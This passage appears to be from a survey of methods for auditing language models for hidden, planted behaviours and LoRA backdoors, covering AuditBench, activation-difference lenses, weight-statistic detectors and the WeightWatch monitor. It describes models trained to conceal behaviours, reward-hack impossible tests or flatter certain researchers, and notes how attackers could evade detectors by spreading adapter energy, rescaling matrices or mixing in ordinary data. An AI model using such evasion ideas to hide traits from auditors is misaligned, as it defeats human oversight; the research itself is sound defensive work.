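A likely reason for the difference is the choice of inputs. The oracle, the autoencoder and the logit lens always returned results for the same 50 general prompts, and the agent couldn't ask for others. The best text tools supplied new prompts and accepted the agent's hints about what to try. AuditBench therefore doesn't show whether activations or replies would reveal more if both came from equally varied inputs. It still sets a demanding standard for weight-based methods, some of which researchers have since tested on these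 models.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with weaker concealment and in 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with KTO. On these demonstration-trained models, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Text completion shows why the document-trained models are easier to audit. With generated prompts, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with weaker concealment and 82.6% on those with KTO. Since the four groups of models are equal in size, the overall rate of 58.0% implies about 31% for the demonstration-trained models. Document-trained models have learned to predict text that describes their behaviour explicitly, so they can produce similar text without the chat format, whereas demonstration-trained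 models have learned from examples that never describe the behaviour.

### Why good evidence didn't always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigation, by giving its output directly to a language model and checking whether the model could identify the behaviour from that alone. In a second test, another model judged whether individual outputs contained strong evidence. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

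Agents sometimes left a good tool unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the version with generated prompts reliably revealed.

Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, so the agent investigated those.

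In other cases, agents had the right evidence and misread it. One behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries clearly described another behaviour, one model's rising enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for flattery.

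This suggests that a more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. The sabotage experiment also supports this, since the human auditor found evidence that the automated summary had left out. But new detection tools may be less useful than claimed, because output that looks revealing to someone who already knows the planted trait may be of little use to someone who doesn't.

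### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Activations can reveal more when the auditor also has the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and looked at only the first five tokens of each. For each position j, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer:

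δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_base)

They read this average in two ways, which together they call the Activation Difference Lens. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and looked at which words the model produced instead. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions.

The method found a subliminally trained model's preference for cats without anyone having to guess the topic. The model was a copy of Qwen2.5 7B that had acquired the preference from number lists. The average difference on web text produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the difference made the model answer a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with one about "cozy cat coffee".

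Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms based on seven models. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six were trained on harmful advice, six were trained to hide a secret word, and the last was the cat-loving model. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 received the method's results and could send five prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the results. The gap was proportionally wider for specific details. The agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 on these for 30% of the organisms, and the agent without them did so for 1%. When it sent no prompts, the agent with the results still identified the topic for 82%.

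Finding the topic of the fine-tuning is easier than finding the trait, and the topic was sometimes enough for a passing grade. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent could pass by saying that the fine-tuning was about baking. For a model trained on harmful medical advice, it could pass by naming either medicine or bad advice. None of the 33 models had a backdoor, so the experiments don't show whether a trait that appears only after a rare trigger would also leave a trace on random text.

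The method doesn't need the exact model that was fine-tuned. Minder and colleagues repeated the test on ten document-trained organisms, using the version from before chat training as the base, so the difference also included all the changes from chat training. The agent did about as well as before.

### Are planted traits too easy to find?

Minder and colleagues see their success as a warning about model organisms. They argue that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every sample in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its training error by representing that subject whatever the input.

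To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the corresponding part from the base model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in two of the three, as expected if the trace were a side effect that harms the model elsewhere. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because replacing activations along almost any direction disrupted that model.

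The trace should therefore fade if the training data are less uniform. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary text. Even one ordinary sample for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade was at most 2 out of 5 for every model. But the models also learned the planted facts less well. This loss was largest in Llama 3.2 1B and much smaller in the other two.

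Mixing in ordinary data makes a test more realistic. Someone could also do this to hide a trait on purpose, since ordinary text is free and the planted facts largely survived in two of the three models. In one experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat. On the resulting models, the activation oracle and the Activation Difference Lens both averaged 2 out of 5, enough to name the topic, and beat questioning only slightly.

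Training that covers many subjects may leave even less to find. When Minder and colleagues applied their method to models given ordinary chat training, they found little or no trace of it. Models adapted to a specialized field had partly readable traces, though weaker than those of narrow fine-tunes. A developer's final model has gone through broad chat training, so a detector that works on a narrow fine-tune may fail on it.

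The same doubt applies to AuditBench, where the researchers also planted every behaviour with a deliberate, narrow fine-tune. Half of the training conversations for the demonstration-trained models were ordinary, which may be another reason those models are harder to audit than the document-trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that traits that arise more diffusely in training could be harder to find than those planted by either method.

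The first version of AuditBench also contained a trait that nobody had planted. Many of the models trained with KTO sometimes continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. The researchers discovered this by having a language model check the agent's conversations for behaviour other than the planted kind. It happened because an average of 11.2% of the training pairs mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a targeted test.

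## What can statistics on the weights reveal?

An auditor can compute a few summary numbers from a model's weights, such as their overall magnitude, and compare them with the same numbers from clean models. Unlike recordings of activations, these statistics don't depend on the auditor's choice of prompts. The simplest take less than a second per model to compute on an ordinary processor, so a model-sharing site could check every file it receives. Most of the research concerns LoRA adapters, because an adapter file contains only the changes from fine-tuning.

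### Size, spread and shape

Singular value decomposition writes an update as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is an input direction, u is an output direction, and σ is a singular value, which measures the strength of the connection between them. An input of length 1 along v₁ produces an output of length σ₁ along u₁. The directions are independent because the v's are all at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The energy of the matrix is the sum of the squared singular values, and its square root is the Frobenius norm, which measures the update's overall size.

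The table compares two updates that each have four singular values.

| Statistic | Formula | (10, 1, 1, 1) | (5, 5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | √Σσᵢ² | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Strongest direction's share of the energy | σ₁² / Σσᵢ² | 97% | 25% |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.03 | 4 |
| Entropy, in nats | −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ | 0.16 | 1.39 |

In the entropy formula, pᵢ is direction i's share of the energy. The first update has one share of 0.971, which contributes 0.03, and three shares of 0.0097, which contribute 0.045 each. Four equal shares give ln 4 = 1.39, the highest possible entropy for four directions. The two updates are almost the same size, so we can distinguish them by entropy but not by norm.

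Some papers use the singular values without squaring them. The strongest direction of the first update then has a share of 77%, and the entropy is 0.79 nats. An auditor must therefore check that two papers use the same formulas before applying a threshold from one to statistics from the other.

Another common statistic is kurtosis, which describes the tails of a distribution. It is high when most values are close to the average and a few are very far from it. Researchers compute it on the individual weights or on the singular values.

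### Why the order of neurons shouldn't matter

Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their weights, doesn't change a network's behaviour, so it shouldn't change a useful statistic either. Suppose the two neurons have the weights (2, 0) and (1, −1). Swapping them turns the list 2, 0, 1, −1 into 1, −1, 2, 0. A detector relying on the first number in the list could flag one copy of the network and pass the other. The weight matrix's norm (2.45) and singular values (2.29 and 0.87) are the same in either order. A layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, so a detector can't learn to recognize them all from examples.

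Adapters for the same base model mostly avoid this problem, because the base model fixes the order of the neurons. But an adapter file stores two matrices, B and A, and many different pairs have the same product, an ambiguity that *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) sets out to remove. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA unchanged. More generally, (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix G. The singular values of BA are the same for all of these pairs.

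Finding them doesn't require multiplying out the full matrix. A standard method, QR decomposition, writes B as Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ as Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. This gives

BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

The Q matrices rotate vectors without stretching them, so the small matrix in the middle has the same nonzero singular values as BA. For a rank-16 adapter, this matrix is only 16 × 16, even if ΔW has 16 million entries.

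Ignoring the ambiguity can make classifiers perform much worse. In one of the W2T experiments, Han and colleagues trained classifiers on adapters for an image generator to infer which facial attributes each adapter's training photos shared. Three classifiers that read the raw numbers in B and A had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Two that accounted for the ambiguity reached about 0.90.

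### Does a backdoor leave one strong direction?

A backdoor is a simple rule that a single part σuvᵀ can implement. The direction v matches the activations that the trigger produces, and u pushes the output towards the attacker's response. Learning to follow varied instructions takes many adjustments, so the energy of that update should be more spread out. This is a reason to expect low entropy in backdoored adapters, but they usually learn an ordinary task as well, and the changes for that task could mask the extra direction.

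*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 500 adapters for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, 400 of them clean and 100 poisoned. The clean adapters were trained on standard datasets of instructions, questions, maths problems and code. Half of the poisoned adapters had a rare token as the trigger, and half had a particular phrase or pattern. The trigger appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples.

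The detector uses only the adapter's updates to the attention matrices in layer 21. It adds the query, key, value and output updates, then computes five statistics on the sum: the largest singular value, the norm, the strongest direction's share, the entropy and the kurtosis of the individual weights. It converts each statistic into a score for how far the adapter is from the average clean one. Logistic regression learns how much weight to give each score and combines the five into one. Kurtosis and the strongest direction's share made up about 80% of the total weight. Entropy made up only 4%, perhaps because it largely repeats what the strongest direction's share measures.

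On a separate test set, the detector passed 49 of 50 clean adapters and flagged 48 of 50 poisoned ones, for an accuracy of 97% and a false positive rate of 2%. The false positive rate is uncertain because the test included only 50 clean adapters, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 11%. Even a 2% rate could produce more false alarms than real detections if backdoors are rare.

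A revised version of the paper keeps the four matrices separate, which gives the detector 20 statistics. It reports perfect separation of backdoored and clean adapters in held-out tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. But the most informative statistic differed between these families, and the base model affected an adapter's statistics more than a backdoor did. Screening adapters for a new family therefore requires labelled examples from that family.

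The layer of the update also greatly affected how well clean and backdoored adapters separated. On a combined measure of separation from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07. A backdoor in an early layer might therefore be much harder to detect.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a different pattern in 30 backdoored adapters and four clean ones. The adapters turned a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a classifier that sorts prompts into attacks and harmless requests. Measures of how concentrated the singular values were did little better than guessing at detecting the backdoors, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64. But each adapter changes 196 matrices, and the variation in norm across them separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones perfectly.

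The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Sorting prompts into two classes is itself a simple rule, so the clean updates may already have been concentrated. A backdoor would then add little distinctive.

The perfect separation is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lelle set the threshold at the highest value among the four clean adapters, so none of those four could be a false positive. The lowest value among the backdoored adapters exceeded that threshold by only about a third of the range among the clean ones.

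Results on other models were much less consistent. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC of the same statistic fell to 0.65, because the random seed used in training affected the norms more than the backdoor did. On Llama 3.2 1B it fell to 0.56, although the average norm separated the six adapters in that test perfectly. The threshold for rank 16 also failed at other ranks, missing every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32.

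Lelle also built a detector that runs each adapter on a set of prompts, and its threshold worked on the 7B model without adjustment. But on the original model, it missed six backdoored adapters when none of the prompts resembled the trigger. The weight statistic caught all six, so it may help to use both methods where the weight statistic is calibrated.

None of these tests involved an attacker trying to fool the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that such an attacker could train the adapter to spread its energy over more directions, though this might weaken the backdoor. Some statistics are even easier to manipulate. On Llama 3.2 1B, the size of B relative to A separated Lelle's adapters perfectly, but an attacker can set that ratio to any value by multiplying B by a constant and dividing A by the same constant, which leaves the adapter's behaviour unchanged.

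### Attacks the detector hasn't seen

Someone screening downloaded adapters doesn't know which kind of attack to expect. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) therefore trained detectors on one kind of attack and tested them on others. They used PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters that contains updates to the query and value matrices.

Z-PEFT keeps more detail than the five-statistic detector. Attention layers have several heads that work in parallel, and Z-PEFT computes 16 statistics for each head in every layer. Eight are the largest singular values, and the others include the norm, entropy and kurtosis. It computes them separately for the query update, the value update and their sum, then applies logistic regression. For a model the size of Llama 7B, the full set of statistics is about 22,000 times smaller than the raw updates.

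The main experiment used adapters that sort news stories by topic. Depending on the attack, the trigger was an inserted sentence, a rare word, a type of sentence structure or a style of writing. The table gives Z-PEFT's AUROC for each combination.

| Trigger in training | Tested on inserted sentence | Tested on rare word | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
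| Inserted sentence | 0.999 | 0.829 | 0.917 | 0.882 |
| Rare word | 0.903 | 0.998 | 0.776 | 0.894 |
| Sentence structure | 0.880 | 0.601 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| Writing style | 0.952 | 0.872 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

Detection is nearly perfect when the attack is familiar and averages 0.87 when it isn't. The worst case, 0.601, is only a little better than guessing. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector that feeds the raw updates into a neural network, was just as good on familiar attacks and averaged 0.82 on unfamiliar ones. Different backdoors do seem to have something in common, but a detector's score on a familiar attack is a poor guide to how well it will find a new one.

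Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the first version of the five-statistic detector. Even on attacks from its own training set, it scored 0.45 for rare words, 0.41 for sentence structure and 0.64 for writing style. The detector was at a disadvantage because it is designed to use all four attention matrices and PADBench has only two. Still, its 97% accuracy doesn't extend to every set of adapters.

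Huster and colleagues (2024) also tested this approach in Trojan-detection contests, where entrants try to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Their linear classifiers take a model's weights as input. Success in a contest has the same limitation if the test models come from the same source as the labelled examples. Hand-made detectors also failed in tests that accompanied Weight Oracles, language models trained to read weights.

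### Reading ordinary properties from weights

Researchers have also tried to infer properties other than backdoors from weights. In their survey of the field, Han and colleagues list Unterthiner and colleagues (2020) among the early researchers who worked directly on networks' weights, for tasks such as predicting a network's performance.

W2T applies the same idea to adapters. It trains a small transformer on the directions u and v as well as the singular values. For adapters trained on a set of school science questions, it predicted test accuracy to within 0.32 percentage points on average. It was much worse at identifying which emotions appeared in an adapter's training text, with an AUROC of 0.61.

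It could also find other adapters for the same task, although it was trained only to predict accuracy. It averaged 66 on a 0-to-100 measure of search quality, while directly comparing the raw weights averaged 36. For maths adapters, though, the direct comparison scored higher, 33 to 25.

Image generators allow a more direct test, because a researcher can change the weights and see the effect in the picture. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) used 8,192 adapters, each of which makes an image generator draw one particular synthetic face, to look for directions in the weights that matched labelled attributes. Moving an adapter along the direction for baldness made the person gradually lose their hair while otherwise looking the same. The directions for "Male" and "Eyeglasses" also worked well, but the one for "Oval Face" had barely any effect.

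These are strong demonstrations that weights contain readable information, but like probes, the methods need labelled examples, here thousands of adapters for the same base model. The face experiment's test was also easier than it could have been. The full collection has about 65,000 adapters but only 9,256 different people, and adapters for the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

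### From an unusual score to a behaviour

A high score shows that an adapter differs from the clean ones in the comparison, but not what it will do. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tried to predict behaviour too, using 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Ten learned to imitate good replies. Another 14 learned from pairs of replies with the preferences reversed, so that eight came to favour harmful replies and six unhelpful ones.

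A classifier separated these three groups perfectly. It used size, spread, and how closely each adapter's main directions matched those of the ordinary adapters, which mattered most. But the test set had only two to five adapters from each group. The ordinary adapters were also trained with a different method, so the classifier may have recognized the method instead of the harm. Comparing the harmful group with the unhelpful one avoids that problem, but the adapters within each group shared a random seed and a type of data, which could have made them easy to recognize.

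Paul then gave the adapters 330 harmful requests. The group that favoured harmful replies complied with 26.6% on average, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary adapters. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72. Most of this correlation came from the difference between ordinary and altered adapters. The altered ones nearly all scored around 0.999, although the group that favoured unhelpful replies complied with only 15.3% of the requests, compared with 26.6% for the group that favoured harmful ones.

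The classifier could also be falsely reassuring. Paul made other adapters by writing steering vectors directly into the weights, and the classifier rated every one as more normal than every adapter with reversed preferences. These adapters produced only incoherent text, so anyone who ran them would have noticed the problem at once. Because they didn't work, they are a poor test of whether the classifier would miss a working adapter from an unfamiliar training method.

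Weight statistics don't reliably show where in the model a behaviour comes from. In Lelle's backdoored adapters, the MLP gate matrices had grown the most relative to those in clean adapters, by 2.9%. To test whether they caused the backdoor, Lelle ran one backdoored adapter on prompts with the trigger and replaced some of its activations with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the gate matrices' outputs in four neighbouring layers cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 10% at best. Doing the same for the matrices that write the MLP layers' results back to the residual stream cut it to 3%, although those matrices had grown by only 1.9%.

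An auditor may learn more from the singular directions than from the singular values. In the revised version of their paper, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction in the update to layer 21's attention output matrix and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. The poisoned adapters' planted response contained a form of the word "hack". When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, a token for such a form ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, it was usually missing from the list. The researchers also had the advantage of already knowing which word to look for.

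## Does comparing a model with its earlier version show what training added?

A weight difference contains pairs of directions as well as singular values. The pairs indicate which inputs fine-tuning affects and what it adds to the output. For incoming activations a, fine-tuning changes a layer's output by ΔW·a. Writing ΔW as its singular value decomposition, Σσᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, gives

ΔW·a = Σ σᵢ(vᵢ·a)uᵢ

The number vᵢ·a is the amount of the input that lies along vᵢ. Each part of the update multiplies that amount by σᵢ and adds the result to the output along uᵢ.

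For example, an update with a single direction could have σ = 5, v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0, 1). Multiplying these gives a ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (3, 4). The base layer in this example returns its input unchanged.

| Input a | v·a | Base output | Fine-tuned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (3, 4) | (3, 29) |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) | (4, −3) |

The update has no effect on an input at right angles to v, and it changes only the second output number. It would be a working backdoor if a trigger produced activations near (3, 4) and a large second output number led to the attacker's reply.

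Repetitive training tends to produce a weight update with one strong direction. On a single training example, a step of gradient descent changes a layer's weight matrix by −ηgaᵀ, where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's outputs, and a is the layer's input activations. If a is the same for every example, all the steps share the factor aᵀ, so they sum to a matrix with one direction. Zhong and Raghunathan give this derivation for an idealized case. Real examples differ, so their updates have many directions, but examples with the same trigger should have enough in common for one direction to grow strong.

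### An alarm for unusual activations

Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, WeightWatch, uses these directions to detect when someone triggers a backdoor. It keeps 40 output directions (the u's) per layer, the 20 strongest from the weight difference of the attention output matrix and the 20 strongest from that of the second MLP matrix. These directions lie in the residual stream, so WeightWatch can compare them directly with the activations there.

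The operator first runs the model on ordinary conversations. After each layer, the software computes the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each of the 40 directions, and records the lowest and highest values. It keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, and skips the last three layers for numerical stability.

WeightWatch then flags any input with a token whose similarity to some direction falls more than 0.01 outside that direction's range. For example, if the similarity has always stayed between −0.12 and 0.15, a value of 0.40 raises a flag. WeightWatch then widens the range to include the new value, so the same trigger might not raise a second flag, and the operator has to act on the first.

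Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, all in versions of Llama 2 7B. The training methods were LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback. Each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger such as "BadMagic" was present. In their main result, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions, with a false positive rate below 1%.

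One exception was a LoRA model with three alternative triggers, where WeightWatch flagged only 67% of triggered completions. Zhong and Raghunathan blame two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the ordinary conversations they had used to set the ranges. When they retrained the model with three invented words as triggers, the share flagged before the model began its reply rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words therefore don't seem to fully explain the missed completions.

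For most of the fully fine-tuned models, WeightWatch also flagged every triggered prompt in versions saved well before the backdoor had fully developed. This suggests WeightWatch responds to text the model saw during fine-tuning, whether or not that text switches on a harmful behaviour.

A simpler monitor measures the overall size of the difference between the two models' activations. On five of the backdoored models, it detected 12% to 97% of triggered prompts, while WeightWatch detected 99% to 100%. Zhong and Raghunathan think the simpler monitor cannot distinguish the backdoor's effect from that of safety training, which also changed how these models process harmful requests. WeightWatch can distinguish them because it measures each direction separately.

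WeightWatch can also detect questions about subjects that a developer has trained a model to forget. It flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter in one such model and 95% of completions about harmful content in another. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security, it flagged only 36%. It wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of ordinary conversations.

### How many ordinary conversations does the alarm need?

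Suppose the operator has recorded n − 1 ordinary conversations and the next one is ordinary too. For a single direction, each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n and falls below the old minimum with the same probability. With t directions, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most about 2t/n.

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 40 = 1,280 directions. The false positive rate is at most 2 × 1,280/n, where n is the number of conversations, so the operator needs 256,000 conversations to guarantee a rate of at most 1%, or 232,000 if the last three layers are skipped. Zhong and Raghunathan used only 50,000 for the backdoor tests, which gives a bound of 5.1%, but they measured rates between 0.2% and 0.7%. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which no two directions ever give a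 false alarm on the same conversation. In practice, an odd conversation is likely to be extreme in several directions at once. The extra margin of 0.01 also prevents some false alarms.

The calculation assumes that later conversations resemble the recorded sample. A harmless conversation in a language missing from the sample could set off the alarm. The false positive rate ranged from 0.07% to 0.39% on multiple-choice exam questions, which were not part of the sample.

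### Looking for a trait before anyone triggers it

An alarm that goes off when someone uses a backdoor comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release the model, so an audit has to find the behaviour before release. Zhong and Raghunathan audited models by examining the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. They acknowledge that this method can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger.

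The researchers audited the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by comparing each with its version before chat training. They ran each model on one million conversations. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarized ten conversations from the high end and ten from the low end, using at most ten words for each group. The researchers then searched the summaries for keywords.

All three models had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. The researchers then tested the models on 50 prompts for which an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit had correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest user, but OLMo and Llama had similar counts despite the large gap in their emoji use.

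OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could also check the directions against it. About 0.1% of the data concerned Midjourney, and three directions reflected that topic. Between 1.7% and 3.7% concerned politics, but none of the summaries mentioned it. The researchers suggest that some training data may not change behaviour much.

The summaries can also lose information. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations were about Chinese politics and the rest covered unrelated subjects, but the ten-word summary described only where the sentences broke off. Such an audit can suggest what to test, but a topic's absence from the summaries is weak evidence that fine-tuning didn't affect it.

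### Translating directions into words

An auditor can translate the directions into words without relying on sample conversations. The logit lens does this by multiplying a direction by the model's output matrix, which gives every token a score. But a token can score highly for reasons unrelated to a hidden trait.

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, demonstrated this with a text game in which the player types commands to find and move household objects. They trained one adapter to play normally, a second to type "inventory" just before the winning move, and a third to type "look" after first picking something up. The second and third adapters followed their rules in 87% and 85% of test games.

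The words "inventory" and "look" ranked first when the researchers applied the lens to the adapters' singular directions, but they and most of the game's other commands also ranked first for the adapter that had neither rule. Each adapter changes many matrices, each matrix has several directions, and the researchers read every direction with both a plus and a minus sign. This produces so many word lists that a common command is likely to rank first in at least one.

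With a lens on activations, Swadha and colleagues found a word specific to one adapter's rule. They averaged the difference between the adapted and original models' activations at 200 points in the games, then subtracted the average for all three adapters. "Inventory" ranked first for the adapter with that rule, and 447th and 5,113th for the others. These rankings may be optimistic because the researchers chose the layer after seeing them.

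Subtracting what adapters have in common can also make readings of their weights more specific. In another experiment, Swadha and colleagues used a neural network that turns documents containing instructions for AI agents into adapters. The updates for two different documents had an average cosine similarity of 0.88. After the researchers removed the shared part, 73% of an adapter's top 40 words appeared in its own document and 11% in other documents, up from 40% and 8%. These adapters stored the text of the document, which is probably easier to read than a habit learned from examples. The same subtraction didn't help with the weights of the game adapters, perhaps because there were only three of them.

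*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* searches for the trigger instead of the response. It ranks every token by how strongly the weight difference in the early layers acts on it. The rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of a raw ranking reflects the base model.

The paper's remedy is to compute the same scores for about five clean fine-tunes and count how many standard deviations the suspect model's score is above their average. A token with a raw score of 9 is unremarkable if the clean average is 8 and the standard deviation is 1. But if the clean average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a raw score of 5 is six standard deviations above average.

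For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", this method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker also trained the model to keep the method's score low, the method failed every time and the backdoor still worked. The score also doesn't show where the backdoor operates, because the backdoor still had a 97% success rate after every weight the method examines was restored to its base value.

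The logit lens also ignores how later layers change a direction from the middle of a model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, corrected for this by first multiplying the direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of the later layers. They tested six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5 4B and a variant of each trained with a penalty for giving the backdoor's words a high probability on ordinary inputs.

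With the corrected lens, a word that names the backdoor appeared among the top ten tokens in 11 of the 12 cases. The penalty pushed these words far down the lists from methods that compare activations or outputs, but it had little effect on the corrected lens's lists. The researchers chose the words in advance, so the result measures how informative the lists are, not how often an auditor would recognize the backdoor from them.

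Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers ranked the trigger as highly in the controls as in the backdoored models. A phrase can therefore rank highly just because the model learned to notice it, so an auditor still has to check whether it changes the model's behaviour.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

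An auditor can also delete most of the directions, without interpreting them, and question the model that remains. Researchers tried this on AuditBench, a collection of models trained not to confess their planted behaviours. They used SVD truncation to keep only the largest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, of each matrix in an adapter, and added the result to the base model. They then gave the model 15 prompts inviting it to describe any unusual habits. GPT-5 read the replies and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour.

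The researchers thought the strongest direction might hold the planted behaviour, and the weaker ones the training against confession. In the adapter they examined most closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction had at least half of the energy. But the theory of training gives no reason to expect two behaviours to separate in this way, and the researchers didn't directly test whether they had.

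GPT-5's success rate was 85% to 98% on the document-trained models and 18% to 38% on the demonstration-trained ones. In one example, a model had the Contextual Optimism behaviour, meaning it gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With its full adapter, it replied that it sometimes hedged too much, but with the truncated adapter it described a tendency to agree with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

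The gap between the two kinds of model probably arises because the demonstration-trained models rarely admitted to their behaviour even before they were trained not to confess, and truncation can at best undo that training. Their adapters also had higher stable ranks, so the strongest direction in each adapter may separate the behaviour from the concealment less cleanly.

For the document-trained models, truncation is less of an advance than it appears from the figures, because text completion with generated prompts had already succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs. Those runs did not use the base model, and they used a different AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

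Having only one planted behaviour per model probably helped too. The researchers also truncated the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, which had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its replies. GPT-5 identified none of the biases with one direction per matrix, and three of them with two or three directions.

### Checking for a particular trait

An auditor who has a trait in mind can construct a direction for it in the weights, then check whether an update points the same way. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2026) describes how to construct one. Fierro and Roger use a system prompt to make a model show the trait and collect its replies, then do the same for the opposite trait. They fine-tune one copy of the original model on each set of replies, without the system prompts, and subtract one copy's weights from the other's:

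w = θ₊ − θ₋

The subtraction removes much of what the two copies learned in common, such as the subject and format of the replies. In a model with two weights, if one copy's weights change by (3, 2) and the other's by (−3, 2), then w is (6, 0), and the shared change to the second weight disappears. Adding w to a model strengthens the trait, and subtracting w weakens it. Fierro and Roger used this to reduce flattery, which is evidence that such a direction affects behaviour and isn't just a by-product of training.

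To check another fine-tuned model, Fierro and Roger compute the cosine similarity between w and that model's weight difference. In the two-weight example, an update of (1, 1) scores 0.71 and an update of (0, 2) scores 0. They built a vector for "evil" behaviour and compared it with updates from data known to cause emergent misalignment and from control data. With a few exceptions, the updates from the misalignment data scored higher. The check didn't require finding a prompt that made the model misbehave, which helps when the misbehaviour concerns subjects far from the training data.

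The result is one number for one trait. It doesn't show when the model would misbehave, and an auditor who picks the wrong trait may see nothing. Fierro and Roger also warn that the vector might match only misalignment that people can recognize, because it comes from recognizable examples. It could also miss a model that reasons its way to harmful behaviour during a task, if training hasn't strengthened a harmful persona.

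### When the base model is missing or untrustworthy

These methods all subtract or build on a base model, which an auditor may not have. Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether WeightWatch could work without a base model by decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly. The table shows the share of triggered completions that WeightWatch flagged in five models trained on poisoned feedback.

| Model | With the base model | Without it |
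|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 99% | 7% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 100% |
| trojan3 | 100% | 45% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 43% |
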